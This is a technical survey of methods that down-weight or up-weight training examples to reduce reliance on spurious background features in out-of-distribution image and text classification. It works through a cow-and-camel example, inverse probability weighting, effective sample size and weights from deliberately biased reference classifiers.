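# Down-weighting environment-biased samples to approximate causal effects in out-of-distribution classification: methods and limits

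## Environments, spurious features and sample weights

An image classifier learns from pictures labelled by people to assign new pictures to classes such as "cow" or "camel". Classifiers often work well on new pictures from the same source as the training examples and much worse on pictures from elsewhere, because an object's surroundings can predict its label almost as well as the object itself. Some remedies give less weight to training examples whose labels seem to follow from the surroundings, or more weight to the rare examples whose surroundings suggest the wrong label. Several authors justify this in causal terms, arguing that a classifier trained on the reweighted data should learn what the object contributes to the label, without the contribution of the surroundings.

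Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the problem using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it at those locations and at nine others in the region. On whole images, the error rose from 19.06% at the familiar locations to 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled. Newer and much larger models have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects such failures in models that process both images and text. In one example, a model classes a person as wet because there is a lake nearby.

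### A thousand photographs

Beery and colleagues also showed that a commercial recognition service could name a cow in an Alpine pasture and miss one on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this into a thought experiment about cows and camels that much of the later literature repeats. Here it is with numbers, for a training set of 1,000 photographs:

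| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is right for 950 of these photographs, or 95%. On a balanced set, with 250 photographs of each animal on each background, it is right half the time, no better than guessing. On a reversed set, with 475 cows on sand and 475 camels on grass, it scores 5%. A rule that uses the animal's shape scores 100% on all three sets.

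Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ of a classifier $f_\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the classifier gives the correct label less probability. The formula has no separate term for the background.

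Shape predicts the label better than background does, even on the training set, so empirical risk minimization (ERM) would learn to use shape if it had unlimited data (Arjovsky, 2019, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*). With limited data, ERM may rely on the background instead, especially when the network has more parameters than there are training examples. Such a network can use the background to classify most photographs and memorize the exceptions.

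How easily a network learns a feature also matters. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) tested this with handwritten digits coloured so that colour and digit nearly always went together. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored 50.34% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained on such unrelated images scored 96.41%. When the task was to name the colour instead, the corresponding figures were 99.97% and 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks, but colour is easier to learn than digit shape, so the correlation greatly reduced accuracy only when the task was to name the digit.

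### Stable and spurious features

An environment is the set of circumstances under which someone collected data, such as a place, a period, a hospital or a news event. Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data, as the balanced and reversed sets do. Arjovsky and colleagues want a classifier that does well even in the worst possible environment. That classifier is the $f$ that minimizes $\max_e R^e(f)$, where $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ in environment $e$ and the maximum covers both seen and unseen environments. No method can find it without assuming something about how the unseen environments resemble the seen ones.

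Suppose that the 1,000 photographs come from two countries, 500 from each, with equal numbers of cows and camels. Cows appear in 98% of the pictures taken on grass in one country and 92% in the other, which gives the 95% in the table when the pictures are pooled. In both countries, every animal with the shape of a cow is a cow. Shape is therefore a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label stays the same across environments. Background is a spurious feature. It predicts the label in the training environments, but the strength of the relation varies, and in other environments the relation may vanish or reverse.

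*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for spurious correlation. A feature has a spurious correlation with the label if the environment still gives information about the label once the feature is known. In the paper's medical example, a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to some patients in each of two hospitals. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between hospitals.

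The test requires more than one environment and a label showing which environment each example came from. Dataset builders commonly shuffle their sources together, and Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this discards the information that separates stable features from spurious ones. Once the data from the two countries are pooled, only the 95% is left. The environments must also differ in their spurious part. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show for a linear model with Gaussian data that without such differences, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable part.

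Statisticians use "spurious" somewhat differently, for any correlation that is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, but both follow the moon, so one can be used to predict the other. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, even though it could well pass Wald and colleagues' test for stability. A method that finds stable features has therefore not necessarily found causes, though many papers use "stable" and "causal" interchangeably. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition.

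### What an intervention changes

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each quantity to every quantity it directly influences. For the photographs, one arrow runs from the animal to the picture, and another runs from the environment to the picture by way of the background. The animal also determines the label. The difficulty comes from a further link between environment and label, because photographers find cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Grass therefore predicts "cow" even though no arrow leads from grass to the label.

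Published causal graphs differ in important details. *Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2025) studies social media posts. In its graph, a causal variable C and an environment variable E both affect G, the observed record of a post and its spread, and G affects the verdict Y, true or fake. If the environment affected the verdict only through the record, as the graph shows, the relation between record and verdict would be the same for every news event, and there would be no shift in that relation to correct. However, the paper's probability model also makes the verdict depend directly on the environment, a link the graph omits.

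To intervene on a quantity, written "do", is to set it from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. A photograph picked at random from those taken on grass shows a cow with probability 0.95. If we lay turf under all 1,000 animals and photograph them again, every picture has grass in it and half of them show cows. So $p(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass})=0.95$, while $p(\text{cow}\mid do(\text{grass}))=0.5$. The probabilities differ because laying turf under every animal removes the information that grass otherwise gives about where the photographer stood.

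Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, apply the same idea to the part of the input that ought to matter. They divide each input into a class attribute $u$, here the animal, and a non-class attribute $b$, here the background. The ordinary conditional probability of a label $y$ and the interventional one are then

$$p(y\mid u)=\sum_b p(b\mid u)\,p(y\mid u,b)$$

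$$p(y\mid do(u))=\sum_b p(b)\,p(y\mid u,b)$$

The formulas differ in one factor. The first averages over the backgrounds in which that animal usually appears, the second over the backgrounds of the whole collection. (The second also needs at least some examples of each animal on each background, and takes for granted that no further hidden variable influences both animal and label.)

The two probabilities agree for the true labels, since the background doesn't change whether an animal is a cow, but they can differ for a classifier's answers. Let $y$ be the answer of a classifier that follows the grass rule. On the cows in the collection, it answers "cow" with probability $0.95\times1+0.05\times0=0.95$. On cows with backgrounds drawn from the whole collection, half grass and half sand, it answers "cow" with probability $0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5$. For a classifier that goes by shape, both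 probabilities are 1. The gap between the two measures how much a classifier depends on the backgrounds cows usually appear on.

This calculation used the background of every photograph, which most datasets do not record. In the causal graph of *Causal Transportability for Visual Recognition* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2022), unobserved concepts influence both the image $X$ and the label $Y$ that a person gives it. As a result, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes from one domain to the next, while $P(Y\mid do(X))$ does not. The paper proves that images and labels alone do not determine $P(Y\mid do(X))$, because different causal models fit the same data and give different values for it. Estimating it requires something from outside the data, such as a record of the backgrounds or an assumption about how to recognize their influence. Methods that infer their sample weights depend on such an assumption.

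### How weights alter the loss

A sample weight is a number $w_i$ that multiplies the loss of one training example:

$$J_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

ERM is the case in which every weight is 1. Now give weight 19 to each of the 50 photographs that break the grass rule and leave the other 950 at 1. The 50 exceptions count as much as the 950 together, and the weighted error of the grass rule rises from 5% to 50%. The error of the shape rule stays at zero. Each cell of the table now has the weight of 475 photographs, so that animal and background are unrelated in the weighted data. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, calls such a reweighted collection a pseudo-population. (The figure 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05, the ratio that inverse probability weighting yields when the backgrounds are on record.)

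Dividing the weights of the 950 typical photographs by 19 would have produced the same proportions, so raising the weights of the exceptions and lowering those of the typical cases differ only in the overall scale of the loss. Lowering the weights of the exceptions has the opposite effect. With a weight of 0.1 each, the 50 exceptions count as 5 photographs against 950, the weighted error of the grass rule drops to about 0.5%, and learning to use the animal instead of the grass reduces the loss even less.

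### Bias belongs to the collection

It is tempting to say that the 475 cows on grass are the biased photographs. But a correlation is a property of a distribution. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation by the inequality $P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$ on the training distribution, where $A$ is some attribute of the input. For cows and grass the two sides are 0.95 and 0.5. Both are proportions over many photographs, and a single photograph has no proportion. (The inequality holds for the shape of a cow as well, so it identifies a spurious attribute only after someone has decided that $A$ is not part of what makes an animal a cow.)

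Whether an image's background helps predict its label depends on the dataset the image belongs to. If a photograph of a cow on grass is moved from the training set to the balanced set, its pixels stay the same, but its background is no longer informative. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces many such correlations to the sampling process, which can create a relation in a dataset that doesn't exist in the world. Asking whether the label of this one photograph followed from the grass or from the cow doesn't help either, because the picture contains both signals and they point to the same label.

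A method that labels individual examples as environment-biased therefore needs an operational test, and methods use different ones. Nam and colleagues call an example bias-aligned if an unintended rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not, so under the grass rule the table holds 950 aligned and 50 conflicting photographs. When the rule is unknown, a method needs a substitute for it. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary classifier for a short time and collect the examples it misclassifies, on the assumption that it learns the easy cue first. Gong and colleagues give each example a hidden variable that marks it as biased or unbiased, and infer its value from how well their model explains the label and the way the post spread.

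These tests lead to opposite treatment of the examples that a model fits poorly. Liu et al. and Nam et al. raise the weight of these examples because they expect the cows on sand to be among them. Gong et al. lower it because they take a poor fit as a sign that the label came from the environment. All three groups want a classifier that ignores spurious features.

Examples can be hard for more than one reason. Nam and colleagues liken bias-conflicting examples to wrongly labelled ones, which networks also learn late. If an annotator had labelled 20 of the camels on sand as cows, a classifier that uses only the ground could not distinguish them from the 25 real cows on sand, and all 45 would have the same high loss. Raising their weights would magnify the effect of the annotator's mistakes, and lowering them would remove half of the evidence against the grass rule.

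## Inverse probability weights when the bias is recorded

Suppose someone has recorded the background of all 1,000 photographs. Each photograph then has group labels, which are annotations of both its class and its spurious feature, so nobody has to guess which photographs are the exceptions. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) divides each photograph's loss by the probability of its animal given its background.

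### Cancelling the correlation in the loss

Do and colleagues derive this weight from the training loss. Let $u$ be the animal, $b$ the background and $\ell_\theta(u,b)$ the average loss on photographs with that combination. ERM then minimizes

$$J(\theta)=\sum_b p(b)\sum_u p(u\mid b)\,\ell_\theta(u,b)$$

The correlation enters through the factor $p(u\mid b)$. On grass it is 0.95 for cows and 0.05 for camels, so getting all the camels wrong there costs a nineteenth of what getting all the cows wrong would cost. Multiplying each loss by $1/p(u\mid b)$ cancels the factor:

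$$J_w(\theta)=\sum_b p(b)\sum_u \ell_\theta(u,b)$$

For the 1,000 photographs, the weights come out as follows:

| | Photographs | $p(u\mid b)$ | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 500 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0.05 | 20 | 500 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0.05 | 20 | 500 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 500 |

The weight depends only on the class and the background, so every picture of a cow on sand gets a weight of 20, regardless of how hard it is for the model to classify.

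The totals add up to 2,000, twice the number of photographs, because the average of $1/p(u\mid b)$ over a dataset equals the number of classes when every class occurs on every background. Do and colleagues write the weighted loss as an average over $b$ alone, without showing the sum over $u$. This is harmless when the classes are equally common, since halving every weight only rescales the loss, but it matters when they are not. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) uses the weight $p(u)\,p(b)/p(u,b)$, which equals $p(u)/p(u\mid b)$ and averages 1 under the same condition. In a collection of 800 cows and 200 camels, both weights would break the link with the background, but this one would keep the four-to-one ratio, while $1/p(u\mid b)$ would make the two classes equally common.

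In practice the weighting has to use the label in place of the animal's true class, so recording the backgrounds does not protect against wrong labels. In the earlier example with 20 mislabelled camels, each of the 45 photographs labelled "cow" on sand gets a weight of about 11. This raises the mistakes' share from 2% of all photographs to 11% of the weighted total.

### From the weighted loss to the causal effect

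The interventional probability $p(y\mid do(u))$ averages over the backgrounds of the whole collection. Multiplying and dividing each term of that average by $p(u\mid b)$ gives the IPW form:

$$p(y\mid do(u))=\sum_b p(b)\,p(y\mid u,b)=\sum_b\frac{p(y,u,b)}{p(u\mid b)}$$

Statisticians call $p(u\mid b)$ the propensity score. In a medical study it would be the probability that a patient with characteristics $b$ receives treatment $u$. Here the animal takes the place of the treatment, the label that of the outcome, and the background that of the confounder, a variable that influences both. (Do and colleagues then rewrite the sum as an average over $u$ and $b$ together, although the left side fixes $u$. Taken literally, their expression gives "probabilities" that add up to 2 when there are two classes. Keeping only the terms for the animal in question repairs it.)

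A classifier has an interventional probability too, $p_\theta(y\mid do(u))=\sum_b p(b)\,p_\theta(y\mid u,b)$. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and therefore

$$-\log\sum_b p(b)\,p_\theta(y\mid u,b)\;\le\;-\sum_b p(b)\log p_\theta(y\mid u,b)$$

The right side, averaged over the animals in the collection, is the loss with the weights $p(u)/p(u\mid b)$. The weights $1/p(u\mid b)$ give a loss at least as large, because $p(u)$ is at most 1. The weighted loss is therefore an upper bound on the interventional loss with either set of weights, but with two equally common classes the second bound is twice the first.

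How tight the bound is depends on the classifier. The next table compares three, using natural logarithms and weights that average 1.

| Classifier | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss | Interventional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.95 to the animal that the background suggests | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.69 |
| Gives 0.5 to each animal, whatever the picture | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gives 0.99 to the animal with the right shape | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

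ERM assigns a lower loss to the classifier that follows the background than to the one that always outputs 0.5. The interventional loss is the same for both, because the background classifier is right on one background and wrong on the other, so its predictions average to 0.5. Only the weighted loss ranks the background classifier last. By Jensen's inequality, the weighted loss bounds the interventional loss, and the two are equal when the classifier gives the same output on every background. Otherwise the gap between them penalizes using the background, which makes the weighted loss a better training objective than the interventional loss.

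Like the formula for $p(y\mid do(u))$, the causal interpretation requires that no other variable influences both animal and label, and that every class occurs with every value of the spurious feature (overlap).

### Effective sample size and empty cells

After weighting, half of the total weight rests on 50 photographs. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision, and the usual approximation is

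$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{2000^2}{21{,}053}\approx 190$$

For a symmetric two-by-two table like this one, the formula reduces to $4np(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of photographs that follow the rule. If 99% of them followed it, the 1,000 photographs would have an effective sample size of about 40.

With so few effective examples, full weights may not be the best choice. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work this out for a linear regression with $d$ features and two groups whose intercepts differ by $\Delta$ but whose slopes are the same. One group makes up a share $s$ of the training data and $t$ of the test data. The expected error has a bias term, smallest when the group gets its test share of the weight, and a variance term, smallest when it keeps its training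 share. The best share lies in between:

$$p^*=\frac{t+\eta s}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{d+1}{n\,s(1-s)}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Take a group that makes up 5% of 1,000 training examples and half of the test data, with 94 features and with the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the intercept difference both equal to 1. Then $\eta=2$ and the group should get 20% of the weight, well short of the 50% that IPW would give it. With 10,000 examples the best share is 42.5%. Holstege and colleagues therefore tune the weights on held-out data, and they report that this generally improved existing weighting methods, most of all when the dataset or its minority groups were small. (They retrained only the last layer of each network. On large networks trained without enough regularization, weights may have little effect.)

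Tuning does not help when a cell is empty. Suppose all 500 cows stand on grass, while 25 camels stand on grass and 475 on sand. Weighting gives cows and camels on grass a total weight of 525 each, but every photograph on sand shows a camel and gets a weight of 1. A classifier that uses the animal's shape on grass and always predicts "camel" on sand can have a weighted loss as low as one that always uses shape, yet it misclassifies every cow on sand. The formula for $p(y\mid do(u))$ also fails here because it includes $p(y\mid\text{cow},\text{sand})$, which cannot be estimated from data with no cows on sand. If there are no camels on grass either, every weight equals 1 and IPW is the same as ERM.

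A nearly empty cell is hardly better than an empty one. If there were a single cow on sand, its weight would be 476, and the result would depend on that one photograph. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that medical records often have this problem, because a confounder such as a patient's other illnesses can take hundreds of values, most of them rare. The rarest value needed for the analysis then limits the effective sample size.

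When the groups are large enough, simple balancing does well. Tan and colleagues trained text classifiers on data pooled from two sources, such as two hospitals, where one label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and then tested them with the ratio reversed. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of class and spurious feature where it does worst. Averaged over three datasets, it was 0.57 for ERM, 0.64 when they repeated examples from the small groups, and 0.65 when they discarded examples from the large ones. None of the 15 more elaborate methods they compared did better than 0.62. By the formula above, a ratio of four to one leaves an effective sample size of 64% of the data, a much smaller loss than in the cow table. But on the dataset where the task was to predict deaths from hospital notes, balancing raised worst-group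 accuracy only from 0.37 to 0.47.

### When a record of one feature is not enough

Schrouff and colleagues tested balancing on data that they built to follow different causal graphs. In the favourable case, the label causes the stable features, as the kind of animal in a picture determines its shape. For this case they used handwritten digits with a band of red or blue noise across the top, to be classified as smaller or larger than 5. In the training data, colour almost determined the label. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, a network trained on these data had an accuracy of 0.72 overall and 0.38 on the worst group. Balancing raised these to 0.88 and 0.84.

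They then added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced the data on the noise colour alone. Overall accuracy was 0.65 and worst-group accuracy was 0.56. Weighting for one recorded feature does not correct for other spurious features, which is how the assumption of no further confounder usually fails in practice.

Balancing also fails when the stable and spurious parts of the input are entangled. For instance, the colour of a bear's fur depends on both its species and where it lives. Schrouff and colleagues simulated this by making the noise colour depend jointly on the digit and the recorded factor, and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

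The correct weight depends on the causal graph as well as on a record of $b$. In another experiment, a classifier predicted from the text of an Amazon review whether readers had found it helpful. The text influences the label in this task, so weights that depend on the label can distort the relation the classifier is supposed to learn. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.09 to 0.40, but the classifier's accuracy on its own training distribution was only 0.57, compared with 0.66 for one trained with equal classes and no further balancing. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend a penalty that makes the predictions independent of the recorded factor, applied without balancing the data first.

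### Balanced batches from several environments

Sometimes a dataset records which environment each example came from, but not the spurious feature itself. Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, try to recover the missing feature and then balance on it. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. The network also receives the label and the environment, so the numbers should describe what the label doesn't determine, such as colour or style. The method then computes the propensity of each class from these numbers.

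It then matches instead of weighting. For each randomly drawn picture, it looks in the same environment for $a$ pictures with other labels and the closest propensities, and puts them all in one training batch. With $m$ classes and perfect matches, the probability of a label given the spurious feature changes from $p$ to

$$\frac{1}{a+1}\left(\frac{a}{m-1}+\frac{m-a-1}{m-1}\,p\right)$$

With ten classes and $p=0.9$, one match per picture lowers the probability to 0.46, and nine matches lower it to 0.1, which is complete balance. But match quality falls as the number of matches $a$ increases, so the best $a$ is a compromise between balance and match quality.

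Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the balanced distribution is minimax optimal, meaning that no other classifier has a lower loss in its worst environment. The theorem assumes that the class and the spurious feature produce the picture in the same way in every environment, and that the two can be separated using the picture. The environments must also vary enough that, for each one where the class and the spurious feature are correlated, its best classifier does worse than guessing in some other environment. The reversed set of photographs is such an environment for the grass rule.

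Recovering the spurious feature also requires varied training data. The number of classes times the number of training environments must exceed $nk$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the hidden feature and $k$ is the number of statistics that describe each dimension. If each dimension is Gaussian with its own mean and variance, $k$ is 2, so two classes in two environments allow only one dimension.

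One dimension may be enough for colour. In a two-class version of the coloured digits, colour was correlated with the label in both training environments but usually indicated the wrong label in the test environment. Balanced batches raised test accuracy from 10.0% to 37.6% for ERM and from 9.9% to 57.2% for CORAL, which aligns features across environments. The labels in this version contain 25% random errors, so no classifier that ignores colour can exceed 75%. With ten classes, balanced batches raised ERM's accuracy from 14.25% to 69.8%.

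The gains on more realistic data were small. Across the seven datasets in the DomainBed benchmark, balancing raised the average accuracy of ERM from 66.6% to 68.2% and that of CORAL from 67.5% to 69.7%. Most of the improvement came from the coloured digits. On the other six datasets, ERM gained about 0.5 points on average and CORAL about 0.1. Both lost accuracy on VLCS, which has photographs from four sources in only five classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small number of classes and sources allows too few dimensions to describe such varied pictures.

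### Common causes, selection and a weighted penalty

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, examine where the correlation between a spurious feature and the label comes from, because the source determines what to adjust for. The correlation may come from a common cause, such as the photographer's location, or from selection. If a picture library rejects photographs that look unusual, cows and grass will be correlated in the library even if they were unrelated in the submitted pictures.

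The paper argues that the bias comes from a form of selection. In the selection graph, the label and the spurious feature both influence the embedding (the internal description of a picture that a network learns). Holding a common effect fixed makes its causes dependent, and adjusting for the spurious feature would then remove the bias. In the paper's common-cause graph, the same adjustment would introduce bias by opening a closed path.

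The evidence for selection over a common cause is weak. According to the paper, if a common cause were responsible, stable features should carry over to new environments, yet ERM trained on digits with a 90% colour correlation failed on unbiased ones. But a common cause would also make colour predictive in the training data, and a network with limited data may rely on colour for that reason alone, so ERM's failure is consistent with both causal graphs.

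Qin and colleagues estimate the propensities without a record of the bias by splitting each image by spatial frequency. They treat the high frequencies (edges and fine detail) as stable and the low frequencies (broad areas of colour and brightness) as spurious, group both parts into clusters, and count how often each stable cluster occurs with each spurious one. They then add the weighted loss to the objective of an existing method, along with a term that trains the network on images combining the high frequencies of one picture with a blend of the low frequencies of two.

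Their error bound grows with $\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\pi_i^2}$, where $\pi_i$ is the propensity of example $i$, so small propensities loosen the bound. For the cow table, with weights scaled to average 1, this term is about 2.3 times as large as without weights, the increase expected from a drop from 1,000 to 190 examples. They accept some bias to avoid very small propensities.

Adding the two terms to Wang and colleagues' balanced batches raised average accuracy over six datasets by 1.1 points for ERM and 0.8 for CORAL. Without the blended images, the weighted term alone raised the average over five of these datasets by only about 0.1 points for either method. The gain appears to depend on the blended images, so it is weak evidence for the weights themselves.

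### Whether to remove the bias at all

All of these methods aim for a classifier that ignores the background, but sometimes the background is the best evidence available. Suppose the animal is too blurred to identify in 100 of the 1,000 photographs, and these 100 have the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. One classifier uses shape and guesses when the animal is blurred. Another also uses shape, but applies the grass rule to blurred animals.

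| | Original mix | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, then guess | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Shape, then background | 99.5% | 95% | 90.5% |

Using the background gains 4.5 points where the old correlation holds and loses 4.5 where it has reversed. Whether to use it depends on how often each case occurs and how much the user worries about the worst case.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) state in *Should Bias be Eliminated?* that using the background as well as the stable content improves prediction if the label still depends on the background once the content is known. Formally, if $p(y\mid c,b)\neq p(y\mid c)$ for content $c$ and background $b$, the best predictor that uses both has a strictly lower expected loss than the best predictor that uses content alone. This holds for a given distribution, but the relation between background and label may differ in the next environment.

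Their method therefore tries to relearn that relation in each new environment. One predictor uses only the content, and another uses the background. The content predictor labels the unlabelled pictures, and the method retrains the background predictor on these labels, correcting for the content predictor's known error rates. On photographs like the reversed set, the method could learn from the clear pictures that sand now indicates "cow", and use that to classify the blurred ones. The correction works only if the content predictor beats chance, and it becomes unreliable as that predictor's accuracy nears chance.

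On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this method reached 83.4%, against 81.5% for the strongest competitor and 78.0% for ERM. Its lead over the same competitor was 0.3 points on the Office-Home dataset and 0.2 on DomainNet. The comparison with ERM is somewhat uneven, since ERM does not adapt to the test pictures. Li and colleagues also concede that the conditions for separating content from background are difficult to verify in real data.

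Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, raise the more basic objection that the environment may affect the label directly. A background does not change whether an animal is a cow, but hospitals may apply different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, so that the same X-ray leads to different labels. In general, no feature of the image can then have the same relation to the label everywhere. IPW would still produce a number for $p(y\mid do(u))$, but that number would be an average over the training hospitals' criteria, and there would be no particular reason to expect it to be right for the next hospital.

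Slavutsky and Blei propose to minimize the average loss over new environments instead of the worst loss. Their model gives each environment a random shift $\gamma_e$, drawn from a normal distribution, which makes one of the labels more or less likely for every input. It estimates the spread of these shifts from the training environments and averages over them when it predicts for a new one. They tested it on four tasks that ask whether a molecule is active in a laboratory assay, with groups of structurally similar molecules as environments. Its accuracy was 0.77 to 0.91, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for ERM, and it was also more accurate on every task than the methods that look for invariant features. The model can represent only a uniform shift, though, and invariant features may do nearly as well if the environment's direct effect is weak.

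Defenders of the causal target reply that it protects against the worst case. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) states a theorem to support this for predicting patient outcomes. If the causal graph is correct, predicting the average outcome given its direct causes minimizes the worst-case squared error over all target distributions. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a similar guarantee for balanced data.

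Both guarantees assume that the mechanism is the same in every environment. This is plausible for the blurred photographs, and the theorems support guessing rather than relying on the background if the correlation might reverse completely. A user who expects most new pictures to resemble the old ones can reasonably rely on the background instead. The mechanism differs between hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, so the minimax argument does not apply there.

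## Weights from a deliberately biased classifier

Without a record of the spurious feature, nobody can count how often each class occurs with each background. Do and colleagues estimate the missing probability with a reference classifier, a model whose outputs set the sample weights for a second model. A classifier given only the background of a photograph could do no better than assign each label its frequency on that background. For a cow on sand, it would assign "cow" a probability of 0.05. The sample's weight is the inverse, 20, the same as when the backgrounds are recorded. Such a classifier is hard to obtain from whole photographs because they also show the animal.

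### Amplifying the easy cue

Do and colleagues follow Nam and colleagues in training the reference classifier with a loss called generalized cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell_q(p)=\frac{1-p^q}{q},\qquad \nabla \ell_q=p^q\,\nabla(-\log p)$$

with $q$ between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$. For larger $q$, the factor $p^q$ shrinks the gradient of every example that the classifier fits poorly. With $q=0.5$, an example with $p=0.9$ keeps 95% of its ordinary gradient, and one with $p=0.01$ keeps 10%.

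This amplifies a bias if the network learns the spurious cue first. Early in training, the network may have learned to use the grass but not yet the shape of the animals. Cows on grass then have a high $p$ and continue to drive training, while cows on sand have a low $p$ and hardly affect it. The network comes to associate sand more strongly with "camel", which lowers $p$ for cows on sand even further. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the cows on sand would have the largest gradients and would eventually push the network to use shape.

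Nam and colleagues saw this difference on their coloured digits. A network trained with either loss classified all the bias-aligned images correctly. The ordinary network was right on about half of the bias-conflicting images, while the amplified one did little better than guessing. With 1% bias-conflicting training images, the second model scored 74.0% when its reference network used the amplified loss, but only 49.9% when the reference used ordinary cross-entropy, no better than training without weights.

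Zhang and Sabuncu originally introduced the loss in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) for data with some wrong labels, where it helps to ignore examples that don't fit the general pattern. The same property is useful for training a biased reference classifier, but here the ignored examples are the ones the second model should learn from.

### From a probability to a weight

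Do and colleagues train the reference $p_\psi$ for a limited number of epochs (passes through the training data). They then read off its probability for each example's own label, invert it and cap the result at $\gamma$:

$$w_i=\min\left(\frac{1}{p_\psi(y_i\mid x_i)},\ \gamma\right)$$

Generalized cross-entropy distorts the probabilities, so the cap does more than prevent division by nearly zero. On grass, cows outnumber camels 19 to 1. A classifier that saw only the ground would minimize ordinary cross-entropy by giving odds of 19 to 1 in favor of a cow. Under generalized cross-entropy, the best odds are $19^{1/(1-q)}$, or 361 to 1 when $q=0.5$, so a camel on grass would get a weight of 362 instead of 20. The cap then determines the weight of most exceptions, and the right cap depends on how rare they are, which the user usually does not know.

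On coloured digits with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, Do and colleagues tried weight caps from 50 to a million and found 200 best. They take this as support for their theory, because $0.995/0.005$ is about 200. A ratio of 200 gives the bias-conflicting images as much total weight as the others. Inverse probability weighting does the same with two classes, but with ten it gives the bias-conflicting images more. For each colour, nine digits share the 0.5%, so $p(y\mid b)$ is about 0.00056 for each of them and its inverse is about 1,800. The best cap therefore matches a milder correction than the correction in their theory.

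Large weights also slow down training. To keep it stable, Do and colleagues rescale the weights so that the largest possible one is 10. With a cap of 5,000, a typical image then weighs 0.002, and since typical images make up nearly all the data, most updates are tiny. The remedy is annealing. Every example starts with the same weight $\beta$, which moves in a straight line to its final value over $T$ steps:

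$$w_i(t)=\beta+\frac{t}{T}\,(w_i-\beta)$$

The second model can thus learn general features from all the images before the exceptions dominate. The best settings reported by Do and colleagues use annealing for only one dataset, Corrupted CIFAR-10. They also tried drawing examples in proportion to their weights. This is equivalent on average to weighting the loss, but it repeats the same few exceptions and usually gave worse results.

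### Earlier weighting rules

Work on language tasks had already used the idea of learning from a biased model's mistakes. In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators often used negation words when they wrote contradictions, so a model that reads only the second sentence can guess many answers. Building such a bias-only model requires knowing where the bias lies. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) weighted each example by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label, but only as a baseline for other methods.

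*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) weights each example by $1/(c^\lambda+\epsilon)$, where $c$ is the confidence of a deliberately biased model that sees only the second sentence. The formula does not specify whether $c$ is the model's confidence in the correct label or in its own answer. In the second case, the rule would also lower the weight of examples that the model gets confidently wrong.

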